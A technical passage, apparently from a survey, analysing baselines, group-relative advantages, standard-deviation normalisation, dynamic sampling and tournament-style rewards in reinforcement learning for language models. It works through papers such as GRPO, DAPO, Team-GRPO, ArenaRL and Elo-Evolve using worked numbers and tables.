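The running average does worse than no baseline here because the prompt is much harder than usual. *Back to Basics* (2024) reported that a leave-one-out mean, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, worked much better than a running average but took more sampling time.

*Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) describes ReMax, a method that uses the reward of the policy's greedy response as the baseline. The policy produces this response by always picking the most likely next word. With right-or-wrong rewards, the baseline can only be 0 or 1, which is a poor estimate of an average reward of 0.25. The greedy response is also used only to compute the baseline, whereas in a leave-one-out group every response is both a training example and part of the others' baseline.

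A *critic* is a network that predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the text so far. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early training on human feedback, the critic is usually about as large as the policy and roughly doubles the memory a run needs, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). If training uses the critic only as a baseline, errors in its predictions make the updates noisier but do not bias them. Many versions of PPO also replace part of the actual outcome with the critic's prediction at a later point in the response. This *bootstrapping* reduces the noise, but errors in the prediction then bias the updates.

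The critic also has to learn the reward model's offset on each prompt, and until it does, the offset stays in the advantages. The abstract of *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* makes the related criticism that PPO can behave differently with two reward models that encode exactly the same preferences. The paper proposes an update that works directly on differences between responses.

A critic can show which part of a long response made success more or less likely, while a group mean gives every word in a response the same advantage. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that extra information can make a critic more accurate without biasing the update, as long as that information is independent of the policy's next word given the text so far. The critic can be given a reference solution, for example, or the other responses in the group and their rewards, but not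 the rest of the same response or its reward. In the paper's experiments, critics with such extra information led to higher rewards than ordinary critics or group means in all four settings. The largest gain over an ordinary critic came on Sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid.

### A group of eight answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the best-known method that uses a group of responses instead of a critic. It samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward. Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.

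This baseline breaks the condition in the proof, because each response's own reward is part of the mean. A leave-one-out mean satisfies the condition. For a correct answer, one of the other seven is correct, so the advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. For a wrong answer it is 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. Multiplying both by 7/8 gives +0.75 and −0.25 again. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this holds for every group of K responses:

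reward − group mean = (K − 1)/K × (reward − leave-one-out mean).

Including a response's own reward in the baseline does no harm. It only scales the update by a constant factor, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. Larger groups bring the baseline closer to the true value, since the variance of the leave-one-out mean is p(1 − p) ÷ (K − 1). *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that as the group grows, the noise in GRPO's update approaches what it would be with a perfect baseline.

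### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group of eight, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The division only changes the size of the step within one group, but across prompts it changes what the policy maximises.

To see why, take a very large group, where the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The expected update is then

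∇p ÷ √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

Without the division, training maximises the average success rate over all prompts. Davis and Recht show that with the division, training maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. An increase of one percentage point in p then counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt that the policy solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one that it solves half the time.

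Small groups weaken this effect, because most groups for very hard or very easy prompts contain only incorrect or only correct answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight produces 54% of the large-group update on a prompt with a 5% success rate, and 93% on a prompt with a 50% success rate. The factor of 2.3 therefore falls to about 1.3. Even so, using the success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they calculate that the division raises extreme prompts' share of the objective's gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

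This weighting isn't clearly wrong. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling of p over p itself, but they note that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under all of them, a correct answer every time. The weighting matters when prompts compete for the model's limited capacity or for training time. Extra weight on hard prompts may then be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, stalled on them. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the division made a model's probabilities better calibrated but slowed the optimisation.

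Dividing by the standard deviation does more obvious damage when a noisy judge assigns the rewards. Suppose seven answers score 7.00 and one scores 7.01. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) computes the variance of a group of G answers by dividing by G − 1 instead of G. With that formula, the answer that scored 7.01 gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as for one correct answer among seven wrong ones. If the difference of 0.01 is only judge noise, the update pushes the policy strongly in a random direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the update's error that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards on the prompt, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound.

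*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of dividing by each group's standard deviation. With a reward model trained on comparisons, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference. A developer who needs advantages of a stable size can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so a group whose rewards differ only slightly still has small advantages.

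No form of division removes a bias that varies within the group. *ARC* (2026) notes that if a reward model favours one style of answer, the resulting gap between styles stays in the advantages no matter how many responses the developer samples.

### Groups in which every reward is the same

Every advantage in a group is zero both when all the answers are right and when all are wrong. Such a group arises with probability

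p^K + (1 − p)^K,

which is 10% for p = 0.25 and K = 8, and 66% for p = 0.05. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the overall rate at 44% for groups of eight. A developer should record the average reward for each prompt alongside the advantages, since only the average distinguishes the two cases.

With graded rewards, an answer can get a positive advantage even when every answer in its group is bad. *BiasGRPO* (2026) describes a case where every sampled answer to a prompt is socially biased. The least biased answer still gets a positive advantage, which the paper presents as a strength because the policy can still improve. But training then reinforces a biased answer, and only the raw score shows that it was unacceptable.

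Groups with identical rewards can still change the policy. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the loss usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and this penalty still applies when all the advantages are zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes adding virtual samples to such groups, which restores a signal but introduces some bias.

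Other methods discard these groups. The best known is DAPO, whose *dynamic sampling* draws extra prompts and keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers. In January 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, showed that this selection distorts the advantages. On a hard prompt, nearly all the discarded groups are all wrong, so the success rate in the remaining groups is too high. Its average is

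(p − p^K) ÷ (1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K).

The table gives the results for groups of eight.

| True success rate | Share of groups kept | Average baseline in kept groups | Average error in the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.149 | −0.099 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.278 | −0.028 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 0.722 | +0.028 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 0.851 | +0.099 |

Estimated advantages are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. If the success rate is below 1/K, the estimate is too low in every kept group, because at least one of the K answers must be correct, which puts the group's average above the true success rate. Larger groups reduce the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors average to zero over all groups, including the discarded ones.

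However, the error changes only the size of the expected update, not its direction. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the expected update on a prompt is a positive multiple of ∇p, and that groups whose rewards are all identical contribute nothing to it. Discarding those groups therefore divides the expected update by the share of groups kept.

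At a success rate of 5%, dynamic sampling triples both the total push towards correct answers and the total push away from wrong ones, but averages per answer can obscure this. The average advantage of a wrong answer is −0.04 over all groups of eight and −0.15 in the kept groups, while the average for a correct answer stays at about 0.83. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) cites this asymmetry to argue that dynamic sampling teaches a model to avoid its observed mistakes more than to strengthen its rare successes. However, correct answers make up 15% of the kept groups and only 5% of all groups, so the total push towards them also triples.

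Whether discarding groups changes the objective depends on what replaces them. If the developer moves on to new prompts, hard prompts appear in fewer of the kept groups but each appearance has a proportionally larger effect, so the balance between prompts stays the same. If the developer resamples the same prompt until a group contains both successes and failures, a prompt with a 5% success rate counts about three times as much as before, while the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate hardly changes.

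Yang and colleagues' remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate and compares each group's success rate with it. If the group's rate is lower, the method multiplies the advantages of correct answers by e^M and those of wrong answers by e^(−M), where M is the difference between the two rates. If the group's rate is higher, it does the reverse. A tunable constant also scales all the weights. For example, if the overall success rate is 0.6 and two of a group's eight answers are correct, M is 0.35. Before the constant is applied, the advantage of each correct answer rises from +0.75 to +1.06, and that of each wrong answer changes from −0.25 to −0.18.

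Adding HA-DW to GRPO and two related algorithms raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points across three models. For Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, and the gain was larger on hard problems. These results don't show that correcting the bias caused the gain. Davis and Recht prove that if weights depend only on whether an answer is correct and how many of the others are correct, the expected update is ∇p times some function of p. Given the running estimate, HA-DW's weights have this form, so its main effect is to change how much each prompt counts. A simpler version that compared every group with a fixed rate of 0.5 achieved more than half of the Qwen3-4B gain, reaching 47.8%.

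### When rewards depend on the rest of the group

So far, each response's reward has depended only on that response. Developers who want varied answers often make it depend on the rest of the group too, for example by giving a bonus to responses that differ from the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., November 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean from such rewards changes the objective.

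Suppose the developer wants to maximise the average reward of a group of K responses. Write own(y) for the reward that response y can expect, and ext(y) for the total reward that the other K − 1 responses can expect when y is in their group. Changing y affects both, so the derivation at the start of this section now gives the true gradient as the average of

[own(y) + ext(y)] × ∇log π(y).

The leave-one-out advantage is the response's own reward minus the average of the others. Its expected update is therefore the average of

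[own(y) − ext(y) ÷ (K − 1)] × ∇log π(y).

With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out, so the baseline is normally safe. When rewards depend on the group, the baseline gives the other responses' rewards a weight of −1/(K − 1) instead of +1. Using the group mean gives the same result apart from a factor of (K − 1)/K. Because the weight is negative, a response gains by lowering the others' rewards, much as a worker in a pay contest can gain by sabotaging colleagues. A baseline from outside the group avoids the reversed sign, but it gives the other rewards a weight of 0 rather than +1.

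The smallest group shows the problem most clearly. Suppose two answers both have a quality of 0.8, and the reward is

quality × (1 + 2 × distance),

where the distance is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two copies of one answer earn 0.8 each. Both answers in a pair always have the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are zero in either case and the bonus for variety has no effect.

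The bonus can backfire. If two answers have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, their advantages are ±0.1 when the distance between them is 0 and ±0.3 when it is 1. The policy therefore moves away from the slightly weaker answer three times as fast when the answers differ.

For a bonus that depends symmetrically on pairs of responses, GRPO keeps (K − 2) ÷ (2(K − 1)) of the bonus's proper weight, where K is the number of responses in a group. This fraction is zero for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches 1/2. A developer can compensate by tripling the bonus for groups of four, but no multiplier works for groups of two. Gao and colleagues prove that when the reward multiplies quality by distance, as in the example, in general no multiplier restores the true gradient at any group size.

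They tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, so the ideal policy would give each answer as often as people there do. The reward for an answer was

2 × (share of the population that gives it) − (share of the other responses that give it).

Suppose 60% of people answer A to a question and 40% answer B. If two responses differ, A earns 1.2 and B earns 0.8, so GRPO favours A. If they are the same, their rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. Every nonzero update therefore moves the policy towards A, until it never answers B.

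The sum of the two rewards gives the right incentive. It is 2.0 for different answers, 0.4 for two As and −0.4 for two Bs. When the policy answers A 60% of the time, the expected sum is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.04 if one response is A, and 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.04 if it is B. Neither answer has an advantage, so the policy stays at the correct 60/40 split.

The experiment's results matched this analysis. The table shows the model's error after 200 training steps, measured as the squared difference between its distribution of answers and the population's on 510 questions that were not in the training data. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

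| Method | 2 responses per question | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO (corrected) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two responses per question, GRPO ended much further from human opinion than the untrained model. The GRPO-trained model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test items. Training with a baseline from outside the group gave an error of 0.13. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help GRPO.

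The corrected method, Team-GRPO, gives each response credit for what it adds to the group. Let R be the total reward of a set of responses. The advantage of response k is

R(whole group) − K/(K − 1) × R(group without response k).

The second term does not depend on response k, so by the baseline theorem it reduces noise without changing the expected update. The first term adds up the rewards of all responses, each with a weight of +1. Suppose a group contains the answers A, A and B, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the other answers that differ from it. The rewards total 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. Without B, the two As would each get a reward of 0, so B's advantage is 2 − 1.5 × 0 = 2. Without one of the As, the remaining A and B would each get a reward of 1, for a total of 2, so each A's advantage is 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1.

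In a group of two, removing one response leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO subtracts an estimate based on the other response and the rest of the batch. The correction needs no extra model calls when rewards are built from pairwise distances, but it needs K extra calls when a judge scores the whole set at once. In Gao and colleagues' exact calculations, the noise with groups of four or more is up to about twice that of a leave-one-out mean. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias.

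On open-ended requests, the choice between the two methods depends on whether users see one answer or several. Gao and colleagues trained the model with a quality-times-distance reward and two responses per prompt, then sampled ten answers to each prompt in NoveltyBench, a benchmark for variety. GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers from 4.33 to 2.65. When asked for a random prime number below 50, for example, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples. Team-GRPO raised the average slightly, to 4.56. But GRPO produced better first answers, scoring 9.04 compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO and 7.58 for the untrained model.

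The error had gone unnoticed in part because the standard argument for baselines seemed to apply. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier paper on a method for increasing diversity. That paper argues that the usual advantage is unbiased because the reward formula does not contain the policy's parameters. The proof instead requires that the baseline not depend on the sampled response. Rewards from contests within a group also violate this condition, with different consequences that the next section covers.

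### What current training runs use

Published work on language models has mostly moved from critics to group baselines. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, achieved strong results with GRPO. Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI describe the same shift. Groups of 8 or 16 responses are common. Some methods, such as Dr. GRPO, omit the division by the standard deviation. Others keep it, including DAPO, which also discards groups with identical rewards. These accounts cover openly described methods and don't establish what closed laboratories use for their largest models.

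Researchers are also using critics again for some tasks. Wei and colleagues cite VAPO and SAO, two recent methods that train with critics on mathematics and coding, with strong reported results against GRPO. One reason is that using groups is inefficient for long tasks. Training has to wait for the slowest response in each group, and an agent that takes dozens of steps still receives only one reward at the end.

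To find out when a critic is worth its cost, Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their explanation separates noise from bias. If B is the number of responses in one update, the expected alignment of the update with the true gradient is about

c ÷ √(1 + ν/B),

where c is the alignment of the average update and ν measures the noise. More responses reduce the noise but can't raise the alignment above c. Suppose a bootstrapping critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a group mean has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses the critic does better, at 0.57 against 0.30. With 10,000 responses the group mean does better, at 0.95 against 0.80.

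In the training runs, PPO's advantage over GRPO disappeared as the number of responses per update grew. On computer terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses, GRPO performed as well as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. On short mathematics problems, GRPO had matched or overtaken every version of PPO by 1,024 responses. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to reference answers or grading tests that were hidden from the policy. Without such material, the critic would probably be less accurate and its benefit smaller.

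## Rewarding a response for beating another response

A developer who has stored a reference answer for each prompt can subtract that answer's score from the response's score during training, or reward the response according to its probability of beating the reference answer. Subtraction only supplies a baseline, but rewarding wins changes what the policy is trained to maximize.

### A baseline or a new objective

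Write g for the gap between the two scores:

g = r(x, y) − r(x, reference answer).

If the reward is g itself, using the reference answer does not change the expected gradient, because the reference answer's score does not depend on the policy's response. If the reward is the win probability, which is σ(g) under the Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement in quality raises the reward by σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)) times the improvement.

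| Gap to the reference answer | Win probability | Gain in reward per unit of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.105 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| +2 | 88.1% | 0.105 |
| +4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |

The incentive to improve is about 14 times weaker at a gap of −4 than at 0, so the reference answers affect how much each prompt counts. Suppose the reference for a medical question was written by an expert and scores 4 points higher than the policy's answer, while the reference for a cooking question was written by a small model and scores about the same as the policy's answer. Training on win probability then gives an improvement to the cooking answer about 14 times the weight of an equal improvement to the medical answer, whereas plain subtraction gives them equal weight.

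On a single prompt, the response with the highest score also has the highest win probability. But when an answer's quality depends partly on luck, as when a model guesses a fact, the curve can give two approaches with the same average score different chances of winning. For example, a cautious answer that always scores 4 points below the reference wins 1.8% of the time, while a guess that matches the reference half the time and otherwise scores 8 points below it wins 25% of the time. Training on wins therefore favours risky guesses when the model is far below the reference and cautious answers when it is far above.

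Judges often name only a winner, so the reward is 1 or 0. At a gap of −4, there is an 86% chance that all eight responses in a group lose, in which case the group has no effect on the policy. Dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the factor of 14 to about 4 in very large groups, but it makes no difference for a group with no wins.

### What contrastive rewards could gain from subtraction

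An early method of this kind shows how easy it is to overstate what subtraction does. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five responses per prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They scored these responses with the reward model and subtracted their average score from the reward during PPO. They claimed five benefits, based mainly on a theorem about rewards of 0 or 1.

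Let q be the share of the policy's responses that are truly good, c₀ the probability that the reward model accepts a bad response, and c₁ the probability that it rejects a good one. According to the theorem, the average reward after subtraction is

(1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(response and reference get different rewards) × (2q − 1).

Shen and colleagues attribute a benefit to each factor. The first reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, the second encourages responses that differ from the reference, and the third gives less weight to difficult prompts.

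The formula does not follow from the theorem's stated assumption. If the reward model is never wrong, and the policy and the earlier model each answer correctly 90% of the time, independently, then the average difference between their rewards is zero, but the formula gives 1 × 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144. The proof also requires the two rewards to agree equally often on good and bad responses, which is false in this example.

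Training follows the gradient of the average reward, so a correct formula for the average would not be enough by itself. Without a reference, the average reward is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)q, and its gradient is (1 − c₀ − c₁)∇q. Subtracting a reference score does not change this gradient.

| Claimed benefit | Does subtraction provide it? |
|---|---|
| Less influence for prompts with unreliable rewards | No, the plain reward already has this property |
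| Robustness when the error rate is the same everywhere | No, the plain reward already has this property |
| Encouragement to differ from the reference | No, the expected gradient has no such term |
| Less weight on difficult prompts | No, the expected gradient has no such term |
| Lower variance | Yes, if the reference scores predict the rewards well |

The experiments, most of which used Llama 7B, fit the claim about variance. People and GPT-4 judged the trained models on about 100 prompts per task. When Shen and colleagues averaged over five reference responses instead of using one, their method's lead over ordinary PPO, measured as wins minus losses, grew from 3 to 28 percentage points on summaries, from 3 to 18 on helpfulness, and only from 16 to 18 on harmlessness. But the method helped most on prompts where the earlier model had scored low, which is the opposite of what the theorem's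 third factor predicts.

Other changes to the training may explain part of the lead. Shen and colleagues multiplied the new reward by

λ = running average of the ordinary reward ÷ running average of the contrastive reward.

If ordinary rewards average 6 and contrastive rewards average 0.5, λ is 12. Differences between responses count 12 times as much relative to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, as if the penalty's coefficient had dropped from 0.05 to about 0.004. At the start of training, the policy is the same model that wrote the reference responses, so the average contrastive reward is close to zero. The formula can then give a λ that is extremely large or negative, and a negative λ would reward the worse responses.

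Shen and colleagues also stopped dividing rewards by their running standard deviation because they found it slowed learning. They don't state whether the PPO runs in the comparison kept this division. Their settings also include a discount of 0.95 per token (a word or part of one). This discount makes a fixed deduction at the end of a response affect the first tokens of a long response less than those of a short one, so the subtraction would change how strongly training favours short responses. A clean test would change only the subtraction and keep the scaling, penalty and discount fixed.

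### When every report loses

Rewarding wins can fail completely if the reference is too strong. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe two scoring schemes they abandoned while training open-weight agents that search the web and write research reports.

Xie and colleagues began with absolute scores. A judge marked each criterion for a report as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The total was close to 1 in about half of all cases, so the scores barely distinguished good reports from poor ones. They then had the judge compare each report with one by a teacher model and record a win, tie or loss. The agent's early reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so the judge recorded a loss nearly every time.

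In the scheme they adopted, the judge still sees both reports, but it gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted sum of these scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives a total J for each report. The relative score is

J(report) ÷ (J(report) + J(reference)).

Training converts this number into one of five rewards. The middle column below restates the cut-offs as a share of the reference report's total.

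| Relative score | Report's total compared with the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Less than 74% | 0 |

A report that loses narrowly now earns more than one that loses badly, so the agent can learn from the reward before it can win. But the reward stops rising once a report matches the reference, so the quality of the reference limits how much the agent can improve from this reward.

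The ratio also cancels less noise than a difference would. It removes a judge's severity when that severity multiplies both totals by the same factor, but not when it takes the same number of points off each. For example, if a harsh judge gives a report and its reference 4 and 5, the relative score is 0.444 and the reward is 0.25, but if a lenient judge gives them 8 and 9, the relative score is 0.471 and the reward is 0.5.

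Xie and colleagues kept one absolute check. A quarter of the final reward depends on the share of citations that the cited pages support, and the agent earns this part only in proportion to its relative reward. They report no training runs that compare the three schemes directly, so the evidence for the final scheme is mainly that the other two produced unusable scores.

### Contests within the group

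Comparing the policy's responses with each other also avoids an opponent that is too strong. The opponents then improve along with the policy, and the typical gap stays near zero.

Each reward in such a contest depends on the rest of the group, so the usual proof that a baseline is harmless doesn't apply. Subtracting the group mean still gives training a sensible goal. Suppose the first of two responses has probability P of beating the second. Their rewards are P and 1 − P, and subtracting the mean of 1/2 gives advantages of P − 1/2 and 1/2 − P. Training can't raise the total reward, which is always 1, but the update from these advantages raises the policy's probability of beating a fixed copy of its current self. The same holds for larger groups if each response's reward is its share of wins against all the others.

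In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used contests between attempts to train agents that plan trips and write research reports. They had noticed that as a policy improves, its absolute scores crowd into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In an example from their training, repeated scores of the same attempt varied about as much as scores of different attempts. Their judge therefore compares two attempts at a time and scores both of them twice, once in each order. The attempt with the higher total wins.

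Comparing all pairs takes many comparisons in large groups, so Zhang and colleagues tested four tournaments that need fewer. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on groups of eight attempts and measured how often its travel plans beat stored plans from closed-source models.

| Tournament | How it works | Comparisons for 8 attempts | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common opponent | Every attempt meets the policy's greedy response | 7 | 27.8% |
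| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records meet for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | An attempt drops out after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | The common-opponent results set the draw for a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | Every attempt meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

The model's win rate was 16.4% before reinforcement learning. Seeding keeps the strongest attempts from eliminating each other in the early rounds. Seeded elimination needs far fewer comparisons than all pairs as the group grows. For 16 attempts, it needs 30 comparisons and all pairs needs 120. The test had only 250 tasks, so chance alone can move each win rate by about 3 points. The results show that seeded elimination is a reasonable choice, but they don't show that it matches all pairs or clearly beats the other designs that use few comparisons.

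The final ranking determines the rewards, which run in equal steps from 1 for the top-ranked attempt to 0 for the bottom-ranked. This keeps the scores from crowding together, but it spreads them equally far apart however much the attempts differ in quality. In a group of eight, the top-ranked attempt always has an advantage of about +1.5 after normalisation, and the bottom-ranked about −1.5. If all eight are equally good, the judge's errors decide the ranking, and the update is as large as it would be for real differences.

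In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) divide the group of responses into random pairs and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, neither response is used in the update. Eight responses form only four pairs to compare, but each response faces a single opponent, so the second-best in the group counts as a failure if it is paired with the best. The method also reduces the reward for longer winners, so one twice as long as the shortest winner gets half as much for its win.

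### How much better than absolute scores?

Zhang and colleagues report that, with groups of 16, ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8% on travel planning. GRPO trained on absolute scores reached 16.4%, no improvement over the starting model. Three features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the whole difference to the use of comparisons.

ArenaRL's judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final answer, while the judge in the GRPO runs scored only the final answer. The evaluation also covered reasoning and tool calls, so ArenaRL's training judged more of what the evaluation measured.

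The evaluation also measures a win rate, so it resembles ArenaRL's training more than GRPO's. One of the evaluation's two judges, Qwen3-Max, had also judged the training contests. With a win rate of 41.8%, the trained agent still lost to the stored plans more often than it beat them.

On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of the time and GRPO 25.2%, but Zhang and colleagues counted only tasks on which the agent produced a valid report. ArenaRL produced one on 99 of the 100 tasks and GRPO on 17. Across all 100 tasks, ArenaRL therefore beat the stored report about 64 times and GRPO about 4 times. Much of the difference came from whether the agent finished before running out of room for text, which a simple absolute check can detect.

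Writing tests provide a better comparison because a judge gave each response an absolute score and the models used no tools. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 out of 100, GRPO 73.6 and the starting model 72.2. Training on contests therefore also raised scores that don't depend on an opponent, and it raised them about 7 points more than training on absolute scores did.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, controlled the comparison more tightly. All runs in their main experiment used the same judge model, training data and 7-billion-parameter policy, and differed only in how they turned judgments into rewards. Their usual tournament was a knockout among eight research reports, with one point for each win. They repeated it with new random draws, added up each report's points and rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research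 reports.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, average of five methods | 8 or more | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

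Three knockouts gave the best result at step 600 but the worst of the knockout results at step 1,100. Repeating the knockout should only make the rewards less noisy, so the scores should rise steadily with the number of repeats. Each row for the contests comes from a single training run, and this pattern suggests that two identical runs could differ by several points. The absolute methods also varied widely around their average, and the best of them reached 50.7 at step 1,100, level with all pairs.

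Contests kept some of their advantage over absolute scores when a model that had taken no part in training rescored the reports from step 600. Runs with one to four knockouts scored 38.6 to 43.1, all pairs 35.5 and the best absolute method 33.5. On a medical benchmark, however, the differences were small: 51.1 to 52.5 for knockouts, 51.7 for all pairs and 50.6 for the best absolute method. Training to step 600 also took far longer with contests: 60 to 73 hours with one to four knockouts and 89 hours with all pairs, compared with 11.5 hours with absolute scores.

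One possible reason that knockouts could beat all pairs, despite collecting less information, is that they put much more weight on being the best in the group. If the judge makes no errors, comparing all pairs gives the best of eight reports seven wins and the second-best six. In a random knockout, the best report always wins three comparisons, but the second-best wins only 1.4 on average, because it may meet the best in any round. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They point out that the tournament reward can't show whether training has converged, since the opponents change with the policy.

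### Choosing opponents by rating

Zhao and colleagues addressed the problem of mismatched opponents by choosing them from a pool. In their method, Elo-Evolve, a policy starts with an Elo rating of 1350 and meets three other models, with starting ratings of 1400, 1700 and 2000. By the Elo formula, it should beat them 43%, 12% and 2% of the time. The probability of choosing an opponent is proportional to

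e^(−rating difference ÷ T),

where T controls how strongly the method prefers close matches. At T = 200, the policy initially meets the weakest opponent 79% of the time and the strongest 4% of the time. As its rating rises, it meets stronger opponents more often.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the same weak model that Zhao and colleagues used to measure noise. The table shows AlpacaEval and MT-Bench results after 500 training steps. AlpacaEval reports a win rate and a length-adjusted win rate, and MT-Bench gives an absolute score out of 10.

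| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Absolute scores | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.6% | 35.7% | 7.76 |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Against Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| Against the rated pool | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

Training against the weakest opponent raised the win rate least, as expected from the flattening of the win-probability curve. Training against the pool did better than training on absolute scores by 2.2 points, or 0.6 after adjusting for length. Even this small lead can't be attributed to comparison alone, because the absolute scores came from a different reward model. The contests also gave no reward to a response more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, so the choice of opponent also limited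 length.

The policy trained against the pool later got worse on some tests. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.04 at step 300 to 7.82 at step 500. In a run with T = 20, which nearly always selects the opponent with the closest rating, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 50.8% to 43.6% at step 900. Zhao and colleagues blame the main opponent at that stage, Qwen3-8B, whose MT-Bench score they say had fallen from 8.15 to 7.86.

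This explanation can't be right. Zhao and colleagues generated and stored all the opponents' answers before training, so no opponent could deteriorate. The scores of 8.15 at step 300 and 7.86 at step 500 are for the policy they trained against Qwen3-8B alone.

The policy may instead have become much stronger than its opponents. In the run with T = 20, its rating eventually reached 2400, while Qwen3-8B's stayed at 2000 because the algorithm updates only the policy's rating. With a 400-point gap, the policy should win 91% of its comparisons, and 47% of groups of eight would contain only wins. Much of the remaining signal could come from the judge's errors. The experiments don't test this, but a developer could check by recording the win rate against each opponent during training.

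### When preferences run in a circle

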